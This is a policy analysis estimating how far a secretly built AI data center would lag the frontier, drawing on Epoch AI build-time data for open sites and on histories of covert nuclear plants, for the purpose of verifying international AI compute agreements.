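# How far a secret AI data center falls behind while it is being built

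## What the estimate compares

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would cap how much computing a developer may use, or halt the training of more capable models. A state that joined such an agreement could break it by building a data center without declaring it (a hidden facility). Secrecy slows construction, and the frontier (the most capable models and the largest data centers of the day) may keep advancing in the meantime, so a hidden facility could be out of date on the day it opens. How far out of date it is affects how long the other states in the agreement have to find it, and how much they lose if they never do.

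In this hypothetical case, a state breaks ground on a hidden site in December 2026 and switches it on in December 2030. The site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), so its chips together match 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) used the same size in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* to examine whether a state could carry out a large training run on the seabed.

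This site would be behind in three ways in 2030. Suppose that an open site of the same size takes two years to build. (Both the two years and the four are placeholders.) The state would then have its chips running two years later than it could have without the secrecy. The site would also be small compared with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, which already has about 1.1 million H100e according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures data centers from satellite images and permits. Finally, the best model the state could train there would trail the best model in the world by some number of months. A government most needs to know this third gap, which does not follow directly from either of the other two.

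### Why enforcement goes through chips

An agreement on AI has to be based on something that inspectors can count. Chips are a better candidate than methods or data because they are physical, expensive and hard to make, while methods and data can be carried across a border on a drive. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for monitoring computing power partly because frontier developers cannot do without it and will probably need more. The chip supply chain also depends on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

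Large data centers are also easy to spot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that distinguish them from warehouses and factories in satellite images: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect and that developers are learning to link many smaller sites into one. However, tracking could still miss some chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a deal between the United States and China, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of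 2025, on Epoch AI's figures, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100e, enough for three sites like the one in the example.

Verifiers therefore still have to search for hidden sites. One goal that any verification scheme must meet, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is to show that no state has undeclared data centers, or large scattered stocks of chips, that it could use for violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for detection, ideally, before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage. By that standard, whether a warning in the third year of construction comes early enough depends on what the site could do when finished.

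A state could use hidden chips to run copies of a model it already has, or to experiment with new methods. The estimate is mainly about whether the site could train a model that the agreement forbids and that competes with the best ones elsewhere.

### The units

An H100e is a unit of peak chip speed. Epoch AI takes a chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format it believes most frontier training uses, and divides it by the H100's rating of 1.979 quadrillion operations per second. A newer chip rated at four quadrillion therefore counts as about two H100e. The unit leaves out memory and the network between chips, both of which affect how well a large site works.

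Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training run in Epoch AI's public figures, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying the chips' speed by their running time gives the FLOP they can perform. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that 27 million H100e running for 100 days would perform about 3×10²⁹ FLOP. At that rate, the 100,000 H100e in the example would perform about 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or about twice the training compute of Grok 4. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the chips sustain about 65% of their rated speed day and night. Still, a site of that size is not negligible in absolute terms. The strict ceilings on training compute that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from proposed agreements range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the site would pass the lowest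 in a little over two hours.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. In practice the term also covers better training data. If methods improve threefold a year, a capability that takes 9×10²⁶ FLOP to reach today will take 3×10²⁶ next year and 10²⁶ the year after. Threefold is close to the estimates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares, which are all roughly three to four times a year. The rate is less certain than their agreement suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess as ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and describes the evidence as shoddy.

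Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that uses methods three times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 3×10²⁶ FLOP in last year's terms. The estimate needs a single scale for chips and algorithms because a hidden program may have good access to methods but few chips, or the reverse.

### From chips to power

Electricity and cooling are easier to observe from outside a building than chips are, so estimates often convert between power and the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s. Teague and colleagues put 100,000 H100s at about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network included. A fair working range is 10 to 15 MW per 10,000 H100s, though the figure could be higher, since applying Epoch AI's general allowances for servers,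 networking and cooling to the H100's 0.7 kilowatts gives 15 to 17 MW.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* equates one gigawatt with the electricity use of around a million American homes. If the example site used H100s, it would use as much electricity as 100,000 to 150,000 homes.

Newer chips do more work per watt. The table compares Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, now and as projected for 2028, with Colossus 2 and with an early phase of a much smaller site in Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* entry, which cost an estimated $0.6 billion. The power figures are for computing equipment only, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to them.

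| Site | H100e | Computing power draw | MW per 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 11.9 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 8.5 |
| Fluidstack Lake Mariner, early phase | 20,000 | 16 MW | 8.0 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 4.4 |

To estimate a site's computing capacity from its power draw, an inspector also needs to know roughly which chips are inside. 100 MW of computing equipment could provide about 84,000 H100e with Omaha's present mix of chips, or well over 200,000 with the mix Epoch AI expects there in 2028.

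### Late, small and behind

Discussions of hidden facilities often run three quantities together. They answer different questions, and they can move in different directions.

The schedule penalty is the months of frontier progress that a state loses because its hidden facility takes longer to build than an open one of the same size. In the example, it is 24 months if the frontier keeps its usual pace. If an agreement has frozen the frontier, the state still waits two extra years but falls almost no further behind.

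The scale deficit is the disadvantage of being smaller than frontier facilities, and building faster does not remove it. If the state could finish its 100,000 H100e tomorrow, the site would still be one eleventh the size of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 set the single-site record at 100,000 H100e in September 2024, so by size alone the hidden facility would be 27 months behind on its first day. The record will also rise before 2030 if builders are free to continue. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million H100e around the start of 2028. A site can have a scale deficit without being secret. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which makes it smaller than the hidden site in the example.

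The capability lag is the number of months since the frontier reached the hidden program's current level. It is usually shorter than the gap in size suggests, because a small site that opens today can use today's methods. The record site has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so if methods also improve threefold a year, the effective compute available at the frontier grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, an elevenfold deficit in chips means a lag of roughly 13 months, less than half of the 27 months that size alone implied. If the hidden program is cut off from new ideas and uses methods two years old, the lag rises to about 24 months, with the same building and the same chips.

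Those figures use the largest data center as a stand-in for the largest training run, which Epoch AI warns is not always right. They also describe a site that opens now, before any agreement has changed the trend. They are useful only for showing how the quantities relate. Adding the schedule penalty to a capability lag measured on opening day would count the two lost years twice, because the frontier of December 2030 already includes any progress made during those years.

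### How large a hidden facility could be

The example used 100,000 H100e because that is the top of the only published range that directly addresses how large a secret data center could be. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state doesn't try to hide its data centers, others can mostly detect them down to about 10,000 H100e, chiefly by satellite. If the state actively conceals them, hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e "cannot be ruled out", though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

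The evidence for this range is thin, as its authors say. The lower figure rests on one piece of open research, a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the method's detection limit could lie anywhere in that gap. The limit is also measured in megawatts, so the equivalent figure in H100e should rise as hardware improves. With the chips that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, a 10 MW site would hold closer to 20,000 H100e than 10,000.

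The upper figure has even less evidence to support it. No one tested whether a concealed site of 100,000 H100e would be detected, and Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment among the subjects their paper doesn't investigate enough. Their one numerical bound comes from chip records. Of 20.2 million H100e produced, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is ten times the top of their range, and it limits how much a state could secretly hold but doesn't show that anyone holds it. Intelligence agencies, however, may well detect more than open researchers do.

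*Additional research for Plan A* also reports that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. It seems reasonable to use 10,000 to 100,000 H100e as a set of cases to work through, but the range is not a confidence interval, and 100,000 is not necessarily the most that a determined state could hide.

### The order of the estimate

The estimate compares open build time with secret build time. Open build time is the number of months from the start of site work until the chips are running, for a project that isn't hidden. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that this ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years for very large sites. There are no public cases of a hidden AI data center to measure, so an analyst has to estimate secret build time from other kinds of secret construction and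 from the time concealment adds to each stage.

A data center needs chips as well as a building, and a state that cannot buy chips openly may take longer to get them than to finish construction. If purchasing and construction happen at the same time, the slower of the two determines the opening date. The analyst calculates how many months longer the secret schedule takes than the open one, then uses the growth in compute and the improvement in algorithms to estimate how far frontier AI advances in that time.

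That conversion assumes that the frontier keeps moving, but an agreement might stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes halting dangerous advances in capability. Under such a halt, a site finished late would be catching up with a frontier that had stopped moving. The analyst has to correct for this before using the site's size and the quality of its methods to judge whether it could train a competitive model.

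## Measuring how long an open data center takes

Most of the public evidence on build times comes from Epoch AI's database of AI data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity by early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The database is most likely to miss sites under 100 MW, and a secret data center would probably be about that size or smaller.

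### Dating a build from above

For each large campus, Epoch AI looks for three dates: when site work began, when the first part of the site began operating, and when the whole facility could draw a gigawatt. The start of site work is the easiest to date. Cleared land shows up in low-resolution satellite images, which arrive about every three days when the weather allows, and local permits can confirm the date. It is therefore unlikely to be wrong by more than a few weeks.

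Epoch AI often has to infer the second date, because the chips start running indoors. By default it adds 150 days to the date when the roof was complete, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing the server racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't in place by then, it waits for evidence of both. Occasionally it has more direct evidence, as when a drone filmed Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, in infrared on August 31, 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026), the roof vents were bright on four buildings in a group of six, and the gas plant beside them was running at about 69% of capacity, which is consistent with four of the six buildings operating.

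The default of 150 days from roof to operation looks optimistic, and is probably closer to a good result than to a typical one. At Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, one group of buildings had its roofs on by May 2025 and was operating that December, more than seven months later. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that the next five buildings to open took about six months and the two after those about nine. Some opening dates in the database, including the one for New Carlisle's first seven buildings, were calculated using the 150-day default, so they can't be used to test it.

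The gigawatt date depends on an estimate of power, which Epoch AI bases on the number of chips when known and otherwise on the cooling equipment visible outside. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that its figures for IT power (the power available to computing equipment alone) fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. To estimate the facility's total power, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for cloud giants such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others.

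An error in estimating a campus's power can cause a large error in timing, because campuses add capacity in steps. New Carlisle's IT power rose to 910 megawatts in March 2026, or about 1.09 gigawatts for the whole facility. If the true figure was a tenth lower, the campus didn't pass a gigawatt until its next buildings opened in October, seven months later. Company statements don't always settle the date, since some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the chips are online.

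### One gigawatt, projected and achieved

The range of roughly 1 to 3.6 years for very large sites comes from Epoch AI, which in November 2025 estimated the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt. The lower end was a projection by xAI, now part of SpaceX, that Colossus 2 would get there in 12 months. Epoch AI also expected five campuses to reach a gigawatt between January and July 2026, one of them only just.

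By November 2026, three of the five had reached the mark, all later than projected. The dates here come from applying Epoch AI's usual multipliers to its IT power figures. New Carlisle reached the mark in March, two months late and 25 months after Amazon began clearing land. Colossus 2 had passed it by mid-June, about four months late, with a build time of 15 and a half months according to the dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, passed it around the start of November, when the last two of its eight buildings are thought to have opened. This was also about four months late, and 29 months after the first clearing recorded in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026).

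The borderline case was Microsoft's campus at Fayetteville, Georgia. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) now lists it at 636 MW of IT power and projects no further growth. Even with the higher multiplier, that is under 900 MW for the whole facility. Meta's Prometheus fell much further short. Epoch AI had expected it to reach a gigawatt in May 2026, but it had 471 MW of IT power at the end of August, and on the current schedule it will pass a gigawatt between January and July 2027. Meta cleared the first land there in April 2022, so the build will have taken about five years, though it started some of the buildings only in 2025.

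The campuses that have reached a gigawatt therefore took about 15 to 29 months, and none has yet done it within a year. At least one slower campus falls far outside the original 3.6 years.

### What made the fast sites fast

The best-known build time in the industry is 122 days, for xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* attaches that figure to a 300 MW facility, which overstates how much was built in that time. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, and lists 100,000 H100e and 139 MW of IT power on September 2, 131 days later. The site didn't reach 278 MW until the following February. Even so, building 100,000 H100e of capacity in about four months is extraordinary. The hidden facility in this report's example is also 100,000 H100e.

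xAI saved time on the building by moving into a former Electrolux factory. It also avoided waiting for the grid. In July 2024 the local utility described an existing substation that could supply 8 MW and a future one of 150 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. xAI brought in mobile gas generators instead, and ran turbines before it had formal air permits, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, point out. By April 2025 an aerial survey had found 35 turbines where the company had been offered permits for 15. Few commercial builders could count on getting away with that, but a government building for itself might not need to ask.

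xAI built Colossus 2 in much the same way, on a larger scale. It began clearing land beside an existing building on February 28, 2025, and had 239 MW of IT power running by October 19, less than eight months later. It put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. *Colossus 1 & 2*, by the energy research firm Cleanview, lists about 1.3 gigawatts of generating capacity for the site and no grid power.

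Abilene is a more useful baseline because its builders started with empty land. Clearing began at the end of May 2024, and the first building's shell was complete by December, according to Cleanview. The chillers were in place by late June 2025, the same month Oracle started delivering racks of chips. Building 1, with 103 MW of IT power, was fully operational around September 26, which was 16 months after clearing began. A 200 MW substation had been there since 2022, which gave the builders a large advantage. They also worked on several buildings at once, so the whole campus could take only 29 months even though a single building took 16.

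Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin took twice as long to open its first building. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) dates the first land clearing to July 2023 and first operation to April 2026, 33 months later. The building's size, 369 MW, can't be the main reason, since Colossus 2 reached 239 MW in a quarter of the time. In satellite images, the building's cooling equipment and generators already looked complete in September 2025, almost seven months before it opened. An inspector relying on those images could have dated the opening half a year too early.

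Slow sites like this one are weak evidence about how fast a determined builder could go. Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025 and later redesigned much of the rest of the campus, and a company with many sites can let one wait. But commercial builders are generally in a hurry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW site in the United States about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value.

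### Announced dates and visible progress

Satellite images have repeatedly contradicted companies' statements about their own schedules. In October 2024 the Emirati developer Khazna announced that a 100 MW data center in Ajman would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists judges that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna's April statement also moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026.

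*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a similar case in New Jersey. The developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a site for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using precast and prefabricated parts. In September 2025, six months in, an executive said the full 50 MW was about to be ready. Images from that month show workers installing rooftop chillers for only half of that capacity, and they were still installing the rest in mid-December. The phase probably took 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast.

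The largest dispute of 2026 concerns a Stargate campus in New Mexico. On June 10 Oracle told investors that it expected delivery to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the site will first get power in 2029, because the gas pipeline it depends on has no approved route. Their evidence came from regulators' files. A satellite can't show that a permit is missing, although it can show construction, such as the foundation work that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported at the site in April.

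None of this means that the whole industry has stalled. In April 2026, news reports began to claim that half of the US capacity due that year would be late or canceled, based on an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that only about 5 of 12 gigawatts were under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reply that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves, and that most of the missing capacity was early announcements that nobody should have expected in 2026. Their forecast for the big cloud companies' sites had moved by about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, and outsiders can't check the underlying data. But the explanation fits the gigawatt campuses above, where projects well under way mostly slipped by months rather than years.

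### Where the clock starts

Published build times depend almost as much on the chosen starting point as on how fast the builders work. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI dates land clearing to February 2024 and lists the same seven buildings as operational by June 2025, which is 16 months. Comparing the seven-month figure for New Carlisle with a figure for Abilene that starts from land clearing would make Amazon seem to build more than twice as fast, although the two sites took about the same time.

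The measured time also depends on the end point chosen. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Abilene's first phase at 13 months, compared with Epoch AI's 16. The first racks were arriving 13 months after clearing began, and it took roughly another three months for the whole building to be running.

Times measured from the purchase of land are much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that going from land purchase to delivery can take more than four years, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention a 100 MW site in Mumbai that opened six years after the developer bought the land. Build time leaves out those earlier years, which is the right choice for an inspector, who can see a bulldozer but usually not a land deal. A site with a short build time may therefore still have had a long preparation.

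### Where the months go

Preparation mainly means getting land, permits and a source of power. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard a project as past its riskiest stage once it has at least two of the three. In New Mexico, the developers had land but lacked permits and a source of power. Environmental officials received about 7,155 comments on the plans for on-site gas turbines and ordered a public hearing. Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which pollute less but need the same pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land.

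Power takes the longest to get. Waiting for a grid connection now takes 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, which is why at least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn gas on site. Gas plants can also be delayed, because some turbines have waits of several years. At Prometheus, Meta started clearing land in June 2025 for a group of five buildings, essentially large weatherproof tents. The first had a roof by mid-October, and all five did by mid-January 2026, about seven months after clearing began. Epoch AI expected the gas plant for these buildings to be fully running by the end of November 2026, about ten months later.

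Building the shell seldom holds a project up. It took six months at Abilene, and prefabricated parts can shorten it further. Fitting out the building takes longer. At the New Jersey site, the shell went up quickly, but late deliveries and the installation of mechanical and electrical equipment then took up most of the schedule.

Companies also have to order the equipment long before they can install it. Most critical items, such as transformers and switchgear, take more than a year to arrive. Several major manufacturers, including GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric, have sold out their main product lines for the next three to four years. One component inside large transformers, the tap-changer bushing, has a quoted wait of three to five years. Experienced companies therefore order while still planning a site, and buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10 to 15% up front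 to hold a place in the queue. A company that ordered its transformers on the day it broke ground would be unlikely to match Abilene's 16 months.

Builders usually install chips last, partly because chips are the most expensive component and lose value while idle. Epoch AI assumes about three months between the sale of a chip and its use, and thinks three months was enough to install 50,000 chips in Abilene's first building. In ordinary trade, chips therefore add little or no time for a builder with an established supplier, since the racks can go in while other work is finishing.

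Clearing the site and building the shell take six months, and fitting out the building, including the chips, takes five to nine more. Together, these stages suggest a practical minimum of 11 to 15 months for new construction, assuming power is available and the equipment arrives on time.

### A baseline for 100 MW

A hidden 100 MW site should be compared with an open 100 MW site, not with a gigawatt campus. If a hidden site of that size takes 48 months, it takes 32 months longer than Abilene's first building, which has 103 MW of IT power and about 127,000 H100e, but only 19 months longer than the whole Abilene campus. The 13-month difference is the time OpenAI's partners spent adding seven more buildings, which the hidden site doesn't have. Using the campus as the baseline would understate the delay from secrecy, and the hidden site's small size already counts against it in the scale deficit.

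Few open sites of the right size have good dates. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* (2026) gives dates for one more, a 133 MW site in Utah where land clearing began in October 2023 and both buildings were probably operational in December 2025.

| Site | Power | Months from site work | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 H100e | 139 MW | 4 | Existing factory, mobile gas generators |
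| Nebius, New Jersey, first phase | 50 MW | 10–11 (from announcement) | New building, prefabricated parts |
| Stargate Abilene, Building 1 | 103 MW | 16 | New building, substation already there |
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 133 MW | 26 | New buildings |
| Khazna Ajman | 100 MW | 26 (company's revised target) | New building |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues averaged the time from the start of a project to its first operating phase for 20 American sites in Epoch AI's database. They got 13 months for sites with their own power and 25 for those that relied on the grid. Because the database may favor unusually fast projects and queues are lengthening, they raised these to 18 and 30 months for a 100 MW site begun now, or 24 on average. Most of the 20 sites were far larger than 100 MW, but the averages cover only the time to the first phase, which makes them more comparable to a 100 MW site. Phillips-Robins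 and colleagues add another 12 months to bring the full 100 MW into use. That seems too long for a site of one or two buildings, given that Abilene's first building filled up in about three months.

Construction time also depends on the country. The same authors estimate 22 months for the United Arab Emirates, 34 for the United Kingdom and 42 for Germany, with less confidence than for the United States. Much of the difference comes from permits and congested grids. A government could give its own project priority for both permits and grid connections, so the faster countries are probably the better guide to how quickly a state could build openly.

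A reasonable baseline for openly building a new 100 MW data center is about 24 months from site work to running chips, with a range of 12 to 30. The low end requires power and equipment to be ready in advance, and the high end applies to a site that has to wait for the grid. This supports the two years that the example assumed for open construction. If the state has a suitable empty factory and can bring in its own generators, the open baseline could be as short as four months, and any delay caused by secrecy should be measured against that shorter baseline.

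## Estimating how long secret construction takes

No hidden AI data center is known, so the closest evidence comes from secret nuclear plants. Governments paid for them, foreign intelligence services searched hard for them, and several are inside mountains. The useful dates for each plant are when site work began, when outsiders found it and when it first ran.

### Secret nuclear plants

At the Natanz enrichment plant in central Iran, thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Iran began building the plant in 2000 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003), or in 2001 according to Iran Watch, which tracks the country's weapons programs. An Iranian opposition group publicly named the site in August 2002, so it stayed secret for at most about two and a half years. The main plant first received uranium in February 2007, according to the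 Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*. That was six or seven years after construction began, but the period includes a long suspension during talks with European governments. Iran ended the suspension in January 2006.

The date when construction began on Iran's second enrichment plant, at Fordow near the city of Qom, is still disputed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)* reports that Iran gave the second half of 2007 and the United States gave 2006. In 2018 Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive, and Albright, Pabian and Stricker conclude from its photographs and documents, in *Summary of Report*, that construction began as early as 2002. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) says work started between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006, which implies a pause. Enrichment began in December 2011, so the plant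 took from four years to more than nine to build, depending on which start date is right.

American agencies looked for a second site after Natanz was exposed, and one clear sign was digging seen by spy satellites, according to Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site*. By September 2009, when President Obama revealed Fordow, they had watched it for several years and thought it was still at least a few months from being able to run, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Exposure delayed it further. When international inspectors arrived that October, they found Iranian workers stripping the pipes out of one hall and cutting away more rock. Some inspectors suspected that Iran was hurriedly converting the site from a design for weapon-grade uranium.

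Syria's reactor at Al Kibar came closer to starting up undetected. According to the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), construction probably began in 2001, and by 2003 American analysts judged that North Korea and Syria were probably cooperating on something nuclear. In 2005 they received indications that the project was in eastern Syria. They then searched satellite images and found a large building near the Euphrates that was already complete on the outside. They couldn't tell what it was for until spring 2007, when they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some from inside the building. Israel bombed the reactor that September, before Syria had loaded any fuel. The last visible piece of construction, a cooling-water system, had been complete for about a month.

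Iran's newer mountain site near Natanz, Pickaxe Mountain, has never been hidden in this way. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, report that their institute has monitored it since construction began in late 2020. In September 2025 the tunnels were nearly complete, but the site wasn't operating. Water was flowing steadily out of one entrance, which may mean that the builders had hit unexpected geology. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more activity there in 2026 than in any earlier year. Much of it was work on the entrances and roads, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026). Hilotin, in *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain*, reports that the site still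 didn't appear to be enriching uranium. It had gone about six years without confirmed operation, although a war interrupted that period.

Outside analysts have just identified another Iranian tunnel site farther south, near Behjatabad. Visible work began there in December 2025, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). By late November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, and the analysts called the pace unusually fast. They don't know what the site is for, though one researcher thinks it may be a missile base.

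China's Project 816 took the longest and never operated. In February 1967 China began hollowing out a mountain near Chongqing for a reactor that would make plutonium for bombs. Up to 60,000 people worked on the project and dug 18 caves, one almost 80 meters high, according to the South China Morning Post. China suspended the project in June 1982 and canceled it two years later. By then, workers had finished 85% of the cavern work and 60% of the installation, according to Our China Story's *World's largest underground nuclear plant in China's Chongqing*. The government declassified the site in 2002 or 2003, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Chinese Nuclear Site Now a Tourist Attraction*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Project 816* (2010) dates the site's first public appearance to April 2010, when it opened to tourists. Foreign intelligence services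 may have known of it much earlier.

The main counterexample is the American wartime plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Construction of a pilot reactor and a uranium separation plant began there in February 1943. The reactor was running that November and the separation plant early in 1944. A third plant, larger than either, took about a year and a half. The public learned of Oak Ridge only in August 1945, when about 75,000 people lived there, but a Soviet agent had been working there since 1944. The project had wartime priority for labor and materials, and there were no satellites to observe the site.

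North Korea did something similar on a small scale in the satellite age. In November 2010 it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges in an existing building at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex that foreign analysts watched constantly. His hosts said they had started converting the building in April 2009. North Korea had probably made and tested the machines elsewhere first.

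| Project | Site work began | Found by outsiders | First operation | Finished before it was found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | 2006 (pilot plant), February 2007 (main plant) | No |
| Fordow | 2002–04, resumed 2006 | Several years before September 2009 | December 2011 | No |
| Al Kibar | About 2001 | Building 2005–06, purpose spring 2007 | Never (bombed September 2007) | Only on the outside |
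| Pickaxe Mountain | Late 2020 | From the start | None confirmed | No |
| Behjatabad | December 2025 | By November 2026 | None, purpose unknown | No |
| Project 816 | February 1967 | Public between 2002 and 2010 | Never (canceled 1984) | Never finished |
| Yongbyon centrifuge hall | April 2009 | November 2010, by invitation | About November 2010 | Yes |
| Oak Ridge | February 1943 | Soviet agent 1944, public August 1945 | November 1943 | First reactor, yes |

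The two projects that succeeded in secret were built above ground, and each took less than two years to start running. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule. The list also can't include plants that nobody ever found, so secret construction has probably succeeded somewhat more often than the table suggests.

### Time due to rock and time due to secrecy

China built a comparable plant, Plant 821, on the surface in the same years as Project 816. Both were secret military projects with a plutonium reactor, and both were sited inland to protect them from attack. China began building Plant 821 in a ravine in Sichuan in October 1969, and its reactor started 50 months later, in December 1973. Swegle and Yeaw (2021), in *China's Historical Plutonium Production*, attribute the cancellation of Project 816 to delays from building underground. Falling demand may also explain some of the difference,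 since China had less need for another plutonium plant once Plant 821 was producing.

Projects in rock can be slow even when they aren't secret. The United States openly built its air-defense command center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Blasting began in May 1961, and the center became fully operational 59 months later, in April 1966. It had to be able to withstand a nuclear attack, and a weakness in the rock forced the builders to add a large concrete dome. A simpler cavern can be built much faster. Norway blasted an ice hockey arena out of a hillside at Gjøvik for the 1994 Winter Olympics and opened it in 1993, about two years after starting.

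Secrecy may add little time to the construction itself. In mid-December 2024, North Korea started a building at Yongbyon that is probably a new enrichment plant. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that the exterior was complete by early June 2025. It took under six months, about as long as the shell of the first Stargate building at Abilene. North Korea hadn't declared the building, but it made little effort to hide the construction, and work inside was still going on in June.

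| | Open | Secret or undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Abilene, Building 1: 16 months | Oak Ridge reactor: 9 months; Yongbyon hall: 19 months; Plant 821: 50 months |
| Underground | Gjøvik arena: about 24 months; Cheyenne Mountain: 59 months | Fordow: 4 to 9 years; Pickaxe Mountain: 6 years so far; Project 816: unfinished after 15 years |

Excavating rock appears to cause more of the delay than secrecy does. Fordow was perhaps a few months from completion in September 2009, so construction would have taken about four years from when work resumed. Even counting some earlier digging, that isn't obviously slower than Cheyenne Mountain. But the projects differ too much for subtracting one construction time from another to give a reliable estimate of the delay in months.

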